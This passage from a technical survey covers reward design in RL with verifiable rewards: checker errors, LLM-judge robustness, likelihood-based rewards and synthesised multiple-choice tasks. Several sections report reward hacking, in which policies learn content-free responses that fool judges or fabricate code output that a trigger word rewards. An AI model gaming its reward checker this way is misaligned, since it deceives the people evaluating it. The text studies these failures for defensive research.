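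Some runs also went better than $J$ would predict. Random rewards, with a $J$ of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. One suggested explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, some of the reported tolerance for bad rewards may be peculiar to those models.

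The unit tests in the fifth row have errors that nobody designed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with ordinary test suites that let some faulty programs through. Close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, but the share of accepted errors did not grow in any of the three model families, and in one it shrank slightly. The suites still accepted correct programs much more often than incorrect ones, and the policy did not learn to exploit the gaps.

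### Why errors that the policy can find are worse

The formula with $J$ treats the false-positive rate as fixed, but the rate shifts as training changes what the policy writes.

A checker with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 has a $J$ of 0.9. On a question that the policy gets right 20% of the time, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.23. If the checker also accepts 35% of responses written in a certain style that contains no answer, that style earns 0.35 on average, so training favours it. A right answer earns 0.95 on average, but the policy mostly lacks the ability to produce one, while the style is easy to learn. As the style spreads to every response, the average reward rises from 0.23 to 0.35 and accuracy falls from 20% to zero.

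Testing the judge before training would probably not reveal the problem. If one response in a hundred has the empty style at the start, the measured false-positive rate is about 0.054 instead of 0.05. Once the policy is right more than a third of the time on a given question, honest attempts earn an average reward above 0.35 and the style loses its advantage. The risk is therefore greatest on hard questions, where there is most to learn.

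Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors by training models to add and subtract decimal numbers. Because the researchers always knew the right answer, they could build chosen mistakes into the checker. When the checker made no mistakes, training raised the accuracy of two small models from about 20% to about 90%.

False negatives, even extreme ones, mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every right answer written in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual. False positives did more damage. When the checker also accepted answers that were close to correct, the models learned to produce such answers. By about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so in almost every group all the answers received the same verdict and learning stalled.

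The most revealing errors were false positives triggered by a single word. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", OLMo3-7B opened with the word but still did mostly sound arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for the clean checker. The model had started writing Python code that was never run, then making up its output. The reward had reinforced a whole way of responding along with the word, and in this case writing code replaced the arithmetic.

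Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses with the trigger would get from a perfect checker. When a trigger is common, accuracy levels off if the trigger tends to accompany right answers and collapses if it tends to accompany wrong ones. Harmful triggers that were rare usually faded away before the policy learned to use them, so the exploitable error did no harm.

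Their results also suggest that error rate is an unreliable way to choose a checker. They took the checker that accepted answers close to the right one and halved its range, so that it accepted near misses on only one side. The new checker made strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of responses, but the policies trained with it did worse, especially OLMo3-7B. The one-sided range probably taught the model to over- or underestimate systematically.

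### A better judge that trained a worse policy

Do real judges make errors of this kind? In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the legal benchmark, compared rule-based and model-based checkers in mathematics, first on fixed responses and then in training. The fixed set contained 8,000 responses to problems from four training collections. GPT-4o labelled each response as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators (kappa 0.93).

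Three widely used rule-based checkers were almost never wrong when they accepted an answer from a strong reasoning model, but they accepted only 86% of its right answers on average. That share fell to 78% on the hardest collection of questions and to below 60% on general science questions. The checkers also missed more right answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems whose answers are more complicated.

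Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid checker. The rule looks at each answer first, and a model judge looks only at the answers that the rule rejects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rule alone and with two versions of the hybrid. One version used a general 1.5B reasoning model as the judge, and the other used the same model after fine-tuning it to grade answers. The fine-tuned judge was clearly better on the fixed responses, but not in training:

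| Checker | Right answers recovered from the rule's rejections | Share of the judge's acceptances that were right | Policy's best average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | – | – | 55.0 |
| Hybrid, general judge | 49% | 68% | 57.3 |
| Hybrid, fine-tuned judge | 62% | 73% | 55.6 |

The general judge raised the policy's score by 2.3 points and increased training time by about a quarter. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward surged at around step 450. To find out why, the team had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. GPT-4o's scores stayed close to the training reward in the other runs, but in this one they fell steeply while the reward climbed. The policy had begun to produce responses with no meaningful answer, and the judge accepted them. The 55.6 in the table is from the run's best checkpoint, before the collapse.

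The team then tested many judges on a collection of such responses. The fine-tuned judge accepted up to 35% of the responses of a given kind. The 1.5B judge from General-Reasoner, which looked good in the previous section, accepted up to 28.5%. A 3B judge called xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted at most about 1%. When xVerify was used in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's to the end, and the policy did at least as well on the AIME competition as those trained with the other checkers. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes a judge easier to mislead, since a response can steer the reasoning before the judge reaches a verdict.

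That explanation is plausible, but the training evidence for it comes from one judge on one collection of problems. A training run in which the policy doesn't exploit the judge also doesn't show that the judge is robust. When tested directly, the general judge accepted several kinds of empty response more than 20% of the time, yet the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues think their 7B policy may have been too weak to discover it, in which case the same judge could fail with a stronger policy.

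Larger judges also make mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that strong judges, including the Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct model that Su and colleagues used, sometimes accept responses with no content even when they have the reference answer.

To fix this, they trained the judge on examples of empty responses. They started with the 160,000 graded answers that Su and colleagues had used to train their small judge. They picked 20,000 of these at random, had GPT-4o-mini write a worked solution to each question, and kept only the first sentence, which is usually just a statement of what the solution will do. They labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to the original data. Models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the combined set, accepted almost none of the content-free responses in the tests, including kinds that were not in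 the training data. The 7B judge still agreed closely with human graders, with a kappa of 0.90, so the extra negative examples hadn't made it too strict.

Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judges only on fixed responses. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar repair that another team tried during training. The repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges, but a new search still found responses that the repaired judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Retraining judges this way fixes the known weaknesses, but others may remain.

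### What the training record cannot reveal

The team noticed the problem in the run with the fine-tuned judge because they had GPT-4o as a second judge. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in general, the training data alone is not enough to detect such a problem.

They consider a fixed checker that accepts every right response and also some wrong ones. If it accepts a share $p$ of all responses, and a share $q$ of those are wrong, then $p(1-q)$ of all responses are right. Suppose that a checker accepts 50% of responses early in training and 20% of these are wrong, so 40% of all responses are right. Later it accepts 60%, of which 40% are wrong. The average reward has gone up by 10 points, but only 36% of responses are now right. In general, reward rises while correctness falls whenever

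$$p \, \frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q) \, \frac{dp}{dt}$$

where $p$ is itself increasing. The left side is what the policy loses because more of its accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is what it gains from getting more responses accepted.

Two effects increase $q$. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so they become harder to reverse as they spread. Second, some changes that make right responses more likely, such as learning to end with a definite number, also make accepted errors more likely. This second effect can also work in the opposite direction and hold the errors back.

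The proof about training data compares two situations. In one, every response the checker accepts is right. In the other, some accepted responses are wrong, but the checker gives the same verdicts. Training depends only on the verdicts, so the prompts, responses, rewards and updates follow the same distribution in both situations. A program that uses only the record of training therefore can't tell the two apart, however long training runs and however much is logged. Even given that some accepted responses are wrong, the program can't be guaranteed to identify which ones. Nor can any automatic adjustment based on the record be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing right responses.

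For the sepsis question from the first section, a careless judge might accept "24 true alerts for each false one", which has the right number but the wrong meaning. The training log would contain that text and a reward of 1, just as it would for a right answer. A person reading the log might well spot the mistake, but only by knowing something the checker didn't use. The proof allows for such outside knowledge and implies that some of it is always necessary.

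Moya and colleagues call such outside knowledge an audit, meaning a reliable verdict on whether an accepted response is really right. They use audits to adjust each training update. The adjustment is

$$u = -\lambda \, P_\perp \nabla p_H$$

where $p_H$ is the probability of the errors that the audits have caught, $\nabla p_H$ is the direction in which that probability grows fastest, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The term $P_\perp$ removes any part of the adjustment that would change how fast the acceptance rate is growing. If the audits cover all the accepted errors that the policy makes, any probability that the adjustment takes from them therefore has to go to right responses.

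In one test, a small language model had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those digits but wrong earlier, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were right. With the adjustment, 97.2% were right when audits covered every accepted response, and 95.2% when they covered a quarter of them.

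These numbers are impressive, but the test was very favourable. The researchers had planted a single shortcut, taught it to the model before training, and could audit it without error. Auditing would also be much more expensive for open-ended work. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses in training. If a checker had accepted half of them, auditing a quarter of those would have taken roughly 670,000 reliable verdicts. That is cheap if a program can supply the verdicts, but impractical if they have to come from a doctor or a lawyer.

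### Remedies

Hybrid checkers are the easiest improvement because they recover right answers that a rule misses. Besides the 2.3-point gain that Huang and colleagues measured, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points for TinyV, a 1.5B model that also reviews only the answers a rule rejects. TinyV adds 6% to the time per step. But a hybrid accepts whatever either of its parts accepts. The rule did not prevent the collapse with the fine-tuned judge, because the empty responses failed the rule and went to the judge. A hybrid therefore reduces false negatives, but its model judge still has to be hard to fool.

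Audits address false positives, and they can take much less work than checking a quarter of everything. In the unit-test experiment, the wrongly accepted programs were concentrated in certain tasks, and Gupta and Joshi found that 16 sample programs per task were enough to identify those tasks in advance. They report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs. Regular checks during training also matter. Huang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o for this at each checkpoint.

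As a stronger fix, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some of the training steps. Doing this every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required it every second step. The policies often kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which is harmless if the trigger is a polite opening word.

A second model can audit the first only if it makes different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes. More judges of the same kind may therefore add little protection.

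If no reliable way to confirm right answers exists, training can still use reliable evidence of failure. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes may have bugs that the tests don't cover. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this asymmetry on responses from Qwen3-4B:

| Task and checker | Rejected responses that are wrong | Accepted responses that are wrong | Wrong responses that the checker catches |
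|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO, public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic, rules of the puzzle | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench, a model looking for errors | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Their method, NOPO, never rewards an accepted response. It only makes rejected ones less likely. For a group of $G$ responses, of which the checker accepts $k$, the quantity to minimise is

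$$L = \frac{k}{G} \cdot \frac{1}{G} \sum_{\text{rejected } i} \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y_i$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. The penalty on a response weakens once the policy has made it less likely than the reference model does, so training doesn't keep pushing down the same mistake forever. The factor $k/G$ deals with another difficulty, which is that lowering the probability of one response has to raise the probability of others, and those might be just as bad. If the checker rejects the whole group, the factor is zero and nothing happens. If it accepts 4 of 16, the penalties count for a quarter.

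Xu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of a model's 16 attempts was right. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. But which method did better depended heavily on the number of attempts. On CodeContests, GRPO solved 37.2% of problems with a single attempt, while NOPO solved 26.9%, barely more than the untrained model's 25.0%. The two methods were level at four attempts. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 67.0%, while GRPO solved 48.5%, less than the untrained model's 51.1%.

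The decline at 512 attempts fits the theory of Rad and colleagues, in which GRPO concentrates on whichever correct approach was most common at the start and drops the rest. NOPO keeps more approaches. That helps if something can pick the right answer out of many attempts, but a system that can't verify right answers during training may not be able to afterwards either. Someone who wants one good answer would be better off with the GRPO model, despite its faulty rewards.

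NOPO also needs a checker that catches a good share of the failures. It scored lower than GRPO only once, by 76.5% to 77.0% on OlympiadBench with Qwen3-8B, where the checker was a language model that flagged only 8.8% of the wrong solutions. A judge for memos or advice could easily have the same problem: it could be reliable about the few definite errors it flags, such as a misquoted figure, but miss most of what makes the advice bad.

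## Can a reference answer give a reward without a judge?

A judge can be fooled because it reads an answer that the policy wrote. Training can avoid this by not grading the policy's answer. The policy writes its reasoning, the training program adds the reference answer after it, and the reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer. In the entropy problem, reasoning that includes the surroundings should make "0" a more likely continuation than reasoning about the gas alone.

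### The identity behind VeriFree

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* calls its version of this idea VeriFree and justifies it with a short derivation. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning trace (everything before the final answer), $y$ the policy's answer and $y^*$ the reference. Suppose that only one wording is acceptable, so a checker pays 1 if $y = y^*$ and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then

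$$E_z E_y\big[\mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}\big] = E_z\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\, \mathbb{1}\{y = y^*\}\Big] = E_z\big[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

The middle expression sums over all possible answers, weighting each by its probability. Only the term for the reference is nonzero, so the sum equals the probability of the reference, averaged over reasoning traces.

Suppose that after a certain trace the policy gives the reference answer 60% of the time. A checker gives a reward of 1 if the sampled answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree always gives 0.6. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's update is less noisy. The difference matters most on hard questions. If four traces give the reference answer probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and the policy samples one answer after each, all four answers will be wrong 57% of the time. The checker then gives no signal,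 but VeriFree still ranks the traces by these probabilities.

The update has two parts:

$$E_z\Big[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

The first part makes a trace more likely in proportion to its reward (in practice, its reward minus the average reward of the other traces in the group). The second part trains the policy to write the reference after that trace, but it has little effect if the trace made the reference improbable.

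The team trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from General-Reasoner's collection, once with VeriFree and once with General-Reasoner's 1.5B judge. On MMLU-Pro, the 8B model's score rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the judge. For the 4B and 1.7B models, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

If the right answer has only one wording, this reward also has no false positives for the policy to find. An empty response earns a high reward only if it makes the policy likely to give the right answer.

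### Why long references are a problem

The probability of a reference is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 10-token reference has a probability of about 0.11, and a 100-token reference about 2 in 10 billion. Unlike GRPO, VeriFree doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, so rewards this small produce practically no update. But dividing would give nearly all the credit to one slightly better trace, because raising every token's probability from 0.80 to 0.82 makes a 100-token reference about 12 times as probable.

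VeriFree avoids the problem by keeping only questions whose answers have fewer than seven tokens. Two other methods change the reward instead:

| Reward | 10 tokens at 0.80 | 100 tokens at 0.80 | 100 tokens at 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole reference (VeriFree) | 0.11 | 0.0000000002 | 0.0000000024 |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Logarithm of the probability (JEPO) | −2.2 | −22.3 | −19.8 |

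*RLPR* uses the average probability of the reference's tokens, which doesn't shrink with length and isn't affected much by one unlikely synonym. But a mistake in one important token doesn't affect it much either. Suppose a ten-token reference includes the number 24 as one token, and each token has a probability of 0.9. If the reasoning leads to a different number, the probability of "24" might fall to 0.01. The probability of the whole reference then drops from 0.35 to 0.004, but the average only drops from 0.90 to 0.81.

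RLPR also subtracts a base score, the average token probability of the reference without any reasoning, and raises negative results to zero. Under GRPO, the subtraction alone would change nothing, since the base score is the same for every response to a question. The effect must come from the floor at zero, which gives the same reward to all reasoning that fails to raise the reference's probability above the base score. Another filter drops questions whose responses all get similar rewards.

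*RLPR* trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics and reached 55.4% on TheoremQA. Without the base score, the result was 52.7%. With the probability of the whole sequence instead of the average token probability, it was 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, wanted to train on answers as long as a mathematical proof. Their method, JEPO, starts from the logarithm of the policy's overall chance of producing the reference. Samples don't give an unbiased estimate of how this quantity changes as the policy changes, so JEPO maximises a lower bound that follows from Jensen's inequality:

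$$\log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \log E_z\big[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big] \;\geq\; E_z\big[\log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big]$$

The bound can be loose. If one trace gives the reference a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, the logarithm of the average is −0.8, but the average of the logarithms is −3.5, because the second trace dominates the latter. JEPO therefore has a second version that averages the reference's probability over several traces before taking the logarithm. With more traces, this bound gets closer to the true value.

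Tang and colleagues report that JEPO did as well as RLVR on mathematics problems with short answers. It did better than RLVR on a dataset that mixed short and long answers, though RLVR could use only part of that data. JEPO also beat ordinary fine-tuning on proofs, as measured by the probability the trained model assigned to the reference proofs in the test set. This measure is close to what JEPO optimises, and it doesn't establish whether the model's own proofs are valid.

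*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) later tested these rewards on two datasets with short, checkable answers and two with long answers (general instructions and proofs), and the results for long answers were less encouraging. With short answers, all the probability-based rewards performed about equally well and slightly better than a checker. With long answers, plain probability gave no improvement. The logarithm of the probability was the only reward that worked on all four datasets, but on long answers it just matched ordinary fine-tuning on the references.

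It also did so by almost eliminating the reasoning. The traces became shorter early in training, and on the long-answer collections they stayed very short. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues added rewards or penalties to preserve the reasoning, performance fell. Training a policy to reproduce the reference with almost no reasoning amounts to ordinary fine-tuning with more computation. For long answers, then, the logarithm solves the numerical problem, but there is little evidence that it teaches a policy to reason.

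### Scoring the answer through the reasoning

VeriFree, RLPR and JEPO all ignore the answer that the policy would have given. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score that answer without an outside judge. Their reward, CER, is the probability that the policy would give the reference, averaged over the kinds of reasoning that lead to the answer it actually gave. For an answer $a$ and sampled traces $z_1, \dots, z_M$, the estimate is

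$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_j \pi(a \mid x, z_j)\, \pi(y^* \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_j \pi(a \mid x, z_j)}$$

One of their questions asks whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference is "No". Suppose three traces give these probabilities (invented numbers):

| Trace | "No" | "Not deterministic" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

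"Not deterministic" gets a reward of 0.56, because the traces that lead to it also make "No" likely. "Yes" gets 0.08. So a correct paraphrase gets a good reward even though no program compares its meaning with the reference.

Wrong answers can benefit in the same way. For a counting problem whose answer is 14, CER gave 0.75 to the answer 14, 0.31 to 13 and almost nothing to 94. The answer 13 is wrong, though Xiao and colleagues present its score as sensible credit for being close, and a policy that gives both 13 and 14 substantial probability will reward both. They also prove that the average CER always equals the average exact-match reward. The two kinds of training still differ, because the update treats each CER value as a fixed number even though it depends on the policy. A full derivative would include that dependence and give the same expected update as exact matching, so any difference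 in CER's effect comes from leaving it out.

These are the average scores from the two main comparisons, which used different models and tests:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, seven tests (RLPR team) | Qwen3-8B, six tests (Xiao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.9 | 38.9 |
| Rule | 52.6 | 51.7 |
| General-Reasoner's judge | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| VeriFree | 49.4 | 48.4 |
| RLPR | 53.6 | – |
| CER | – | 52.3 |

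RLPR and CER each came first by a point or less in the comparison their inventors ran. VeriFree lost to the judge in both comparisons, reversing its original result. Xiao and colleagues chose their training questions by subject and difficulty rather than by answer length, so long references may have lowered VeriFree's scores. These results suggest that a policy can learn about as much from its own probabilities as from a small judge, as long as the references are short.

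Doing without a judge saves memory but not always time. Training a 4B policy took 57.5 hours with the judge and 67.4 hours with the best version of CER, which compares every answer with 16 traces. A version with four traces took 55.6 hours and scored slightly lower.

### The policy's beliefs become part of the reward

A matching judge applies the same standard throughout training, but when the reward is the probability the policy assigns to the reference answer, each update also changes how later attempts are scored. The reward can therefore rise because the reasoning improved or because the policy became more likely to produce the reference answer regardless of the reasoning.

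A policy that has memorized an answer will give it a high probability after almost any trace, including a bad one. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* describes a trace that ends with "7 apples" when the reference is 6. JEPO's update includes a term that trains the policy to write the reference after every trace with equal weight, so it would train the policy to answer 6 after a trace that concludes 7. VeriFree reduces the weight when the trace makes 6 unlikely, but that protection is weak if the policy has memorized the 6. With either method, the policy's answer may stop depending on its stated reasoning.

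During VeriFree's 8B run, the policy's average confidence in the references had a correlation of 0.82 with its accuracy on MMLU-Pro. This is weak evidence that these probabilities track correctness, since both rose during training and any two rising quantities will correlate. *RLPR* reports a better test, in which people marked eight responses to each of 100 questions. On the general questions, General-Reasoner's judge had an area under the curve of 0.69, with ties between responses counting half. The average token probability did better, even when a model with only 0.5 billion parameters computed it. This measure favours graded scores over yes-or-no judgements, but the result suggests that even small models can identify which reasoning fits a short reference.

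### When other answers are also right

The identity behind VeriFree assumes a single acceptable wording. If the reference is "myocardial infarction" and sound reasoning leads the policy to write "heart attack" 70% of the time, the reward is at most 0.3 even though every answer is right. This does limited harm for short answers, because good traces all lose a similar share of their reward and still score higher than bad ones. In the VeriFree experiments, adding other correct forms of the answer to a set of mathematics problems improved the results only slightly.

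Answers that differ from the reference in substance are a harder case. A memo that recommends trying the sepsis system on one ward may be as good as a reference memo that recommends testing it on past records. But the reasoning behind the first memo makes the reference text less likely, so training would discourage that reasoning.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, a different team from the two Huang groups in earlier sections, try to make room for other answers. They add a small bonus to RLPR's reward. Let $r(y^*)$ and $r(y)$ be the average token probabilities of the reference and of the policy's own answer after the same reasoning, and let $\Delta$ be $r(y^*) - r(y)$, or zero if that is negative. The reward is

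$$0.99\, r(y^*) + 0.01\, \Delta \quad \text{if } \Delta \leq \frac{r(y^*)}{10}$$

and just $0.99\, r(y^*)$ otherwise. The idea is that if the reasoning makes both answers almost equally likely, they are probably both right, so the policy should get some credit for the less obvious one. Nothing checks that they agree. The bonus is also tiny. If $r(y^*)$ is 0.8, the main term is 0.792 and the bonus is at most 0.0008, so it can matter only when the responses in a group are nearly tied.

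Qwen2.5-7B reportedly still averaged much higher with DARL (46.5) than with RLPR (37.0) on seven tests of logic, programming and writing. But most of that gain may not come from the diversity bonus. Huang and colleagues also trained a version without the bonus and compared it on three of these tests. RLPR averaged 52.8, the version without the bonus 59.2, and full DARL 62.6. The version without the bonus therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement on these three tests, even though it should be almost the same as RLPR.

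The direct test of diversity used another model to reword the references, and DARL gave these rewordings higher probabilities than RLPR did. This is evidence that DARL tolerates other wordings of the same answer. The test did not include answers that differ in substance, such as a memo with a different recommendation.

### Checking a long response piece by piece

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward from small checks that a program can run, rather than from the policy's probabilities. Its method, RLVRR, derives these checks from a good response to an open-ended prompt. GPT-4o-mini writes the reference, lists the key points that a response must address, and picks keywords of one or two words from the reference for each point. It also writes short Python programs that test style, such as length and formatting, and gives each program a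 weight. The reward is the average of the content score and the style score.

For a key point $m$, let $K^m_{\text{ref}}$ and $K^m_y$ be the sequences of its keywords in the reference and in the policy's response. The content score is

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{length of LCS}(K^m_{\text{ref}}, K^m_y)}{\max(\text{length of } K^m_{\text{ref}},\ \text{length of } K^m_y)}$$

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest list of keywords that appears in both sequences in the same order. Suppose one key point in the sepsis memo has the keywords "local validation", "false alerts" and "staffing", in that order. A response with all three in order scores 1. If it mentions "false alerts" five times, its sequence has seven entries and the score falls to 3/7.

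That penalty proved essential. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the share of keywords present without it, the policy wrote bloated responses to include more keywords, and its average score on five open-ended benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8. Removing the content reward altogether gave 18.1. Even with the penalty, the formula doesn't check what a response means. A memo that says "skip local validation, since false alerts are no burden on staffing" would score 1 on this key point while giving the opposite advice.

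The policies did improve on the benchmarks. These are the averages after training on 10,000 prompts, except where the table gives another number:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric grader | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 |

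RLVRR scores only about a point higher than fine-tuning, but it uses a tenth of the data, and its checks add less than 1% to training time. It still led, 28.9 to 28.3, when the open model Llama3-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4o-mini.

Jiang and colleagues also claim that RLVRR preserves diversity. They sampled five responses to each prompt and used Self-BLEU to measure how much their wording overlapped. A lower score means more varied responses. RLVRR scored 24.0, the reward model 23.9 and Qwen's own instruction-tuned model 23.7. These figures support the claim that RLVRR is no more repetitive than the two alternatives, but they don't show that it increases diversity.

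Self-BLEU is also a poor test of the main worry. The keywords make up only about 15% of a reference, so a policy can vary the rest of the wording while making the same points in the same order every time. Five memos could share few phrases yet all recommend local validation. A more direct test would count the different recommendations in a large sample of the policy's responses before and after training.

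## How are free-form tasks rewritten as questions with definite answers?

Keyword checks and probability-based rewards both rely on a reference text, so a good answer that differs from it in substance loses credit. Another approach is to change the question so that only one answer is right. The policy then picks an option or names a player instead of writing a memo or a proof, which makes checking trivial. But this trains a different skill from the one people want, so the benefit depends on how much of the training carries over to the open-ended task.

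### Hiding part of a document

Su and colleagues made free-form questions by deleting the wrong options from exam questions. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, did the opposite. They took texts that had no options and had a language model write some. Their method, published in January 2026, has four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads a text, such as a worked solution from a textbook, and cuts out several consecutive steps that matter to the reasoning.
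2. The removed steps become the correct option.
3. GPT-5 writes wrong options that should resemble the removed steps in style and length.
4. The policy sees the text with the gap, along with nine options in random order, and earns the reward if it picks the removed steps.

Here is a made-up item with four options instead of nine:

> A hospital admits 1,000 patients, and 50 of them have sepsis. Its alert flags 200 patients, including 40 of those 50. ____ Many nurses therefore stop responding to the alert.
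>
> A. The alert misses four out of five cases.
>
> B. The alert catches four out of five cases, but four out of five flagged patients don't have sepsis.
>
> C. The alert catches every case, but half of the flagged patients don't have sepsis.
>
> D. The alert catches four out of five cases, and only one out of five flagged patients doesn't have sepsis.

The correct answer is B, so nobody had to decide whether a free-form explanation of the alert was good enough. The same method therefore works on texts that are usually left out of RLVR. Lu and colleagues used olympiad mathematics from an online forum (including full proofs), programming problems without test cases, and textbook questions whose answers run to several paragraphs, and produced more than 700,000 questions.

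They also tried a version without options, in which the policy writes the missing steps and a model judge compares them with the original. A 1.5B model failed every attempt on more than 83% of the mathematics questions, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from scratch.

The main experiments started with models that had stopped improving on existing RLVR data. One was ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had already used over 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. These are its gains, in percentage points, after another 1,100 hours:

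| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data only | +0.63 | +0.95 | +0.13 |
| Existing data and the new questions | +2.71 | +2.12 | +3.48 |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct stopped improving much sooner, after about 300 steps. Further training on the existing data lowered its mathematics average from 71.7% to 70.4%, while adding the new questions raised it to 73.8%. The run with the new questions was longer, at 270 steps instead of 156, so the end points aren't fully comparable. Most of the benchmarks require the model to produce an answer, so something it learned from choosing options also helped it produce answers. But the existing data stayed in the mixture, and most of it already required the model to write its own answers. These runs show that multiple-choice questions are a useful supplement to such tasks, but they didn't test the questions alone.

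Lu and colleagues also made 180,000 questions about cybersecurity from web pages. After 100 training steps on them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on three security tests rose from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of that increase came from CTI-MCQ, where the score rose from 63.4% to 73.8%. CTI-MCQ is itself a multiple-choice test, so the gain could reflect better knowledge of security, practice with the format, or both.

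### The same questions in several languages

A later study by Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, had a better control. They made the same kind of questions from English texts on medicine and cybersecurity, then used them to train models for other languages. Every training run included general questions on science, mathematics and following instructions, and the control run used only those.

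Their procedure is stricter about the correct option. After a language model chooses the span to remove, a program checks that the span occurs in the passage. If it doesn't, the question is retried or discarded. This stops the model from using a paraphrase of the missing text as the correct option.

The researchers then translated the questions and made versions that mix English and Korean. Some have the passage in one language and the options in the other, while others insert phrases from one language into a passage in the other. The correct letter stays the same, so the checker doesn't need to change. The mixed questions are meant to give a small model practice in connecting the two languages, because it may have learned a fact in English but fail to use it when the question is in Korean.

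These are the average scores of SmolLM3-3B on Korean versions of three cybersecurity tests:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 46.1 |
| General questions only | 50.2 |
| With English security questions | 54.6 |
| With Korean security questions | 58.5 |
| With both, in separate questions | 55.8 |
| With separate and mixed-language questions | 61.5 |

About 4 of the 15 points come from general reinforcement learning, and most of the rest come from questions on the subject. When Park and colleagues repeated the runs with three random seeds, mixed-language questions still did better than Korean questions alone (61.5% compared with 58.7%).

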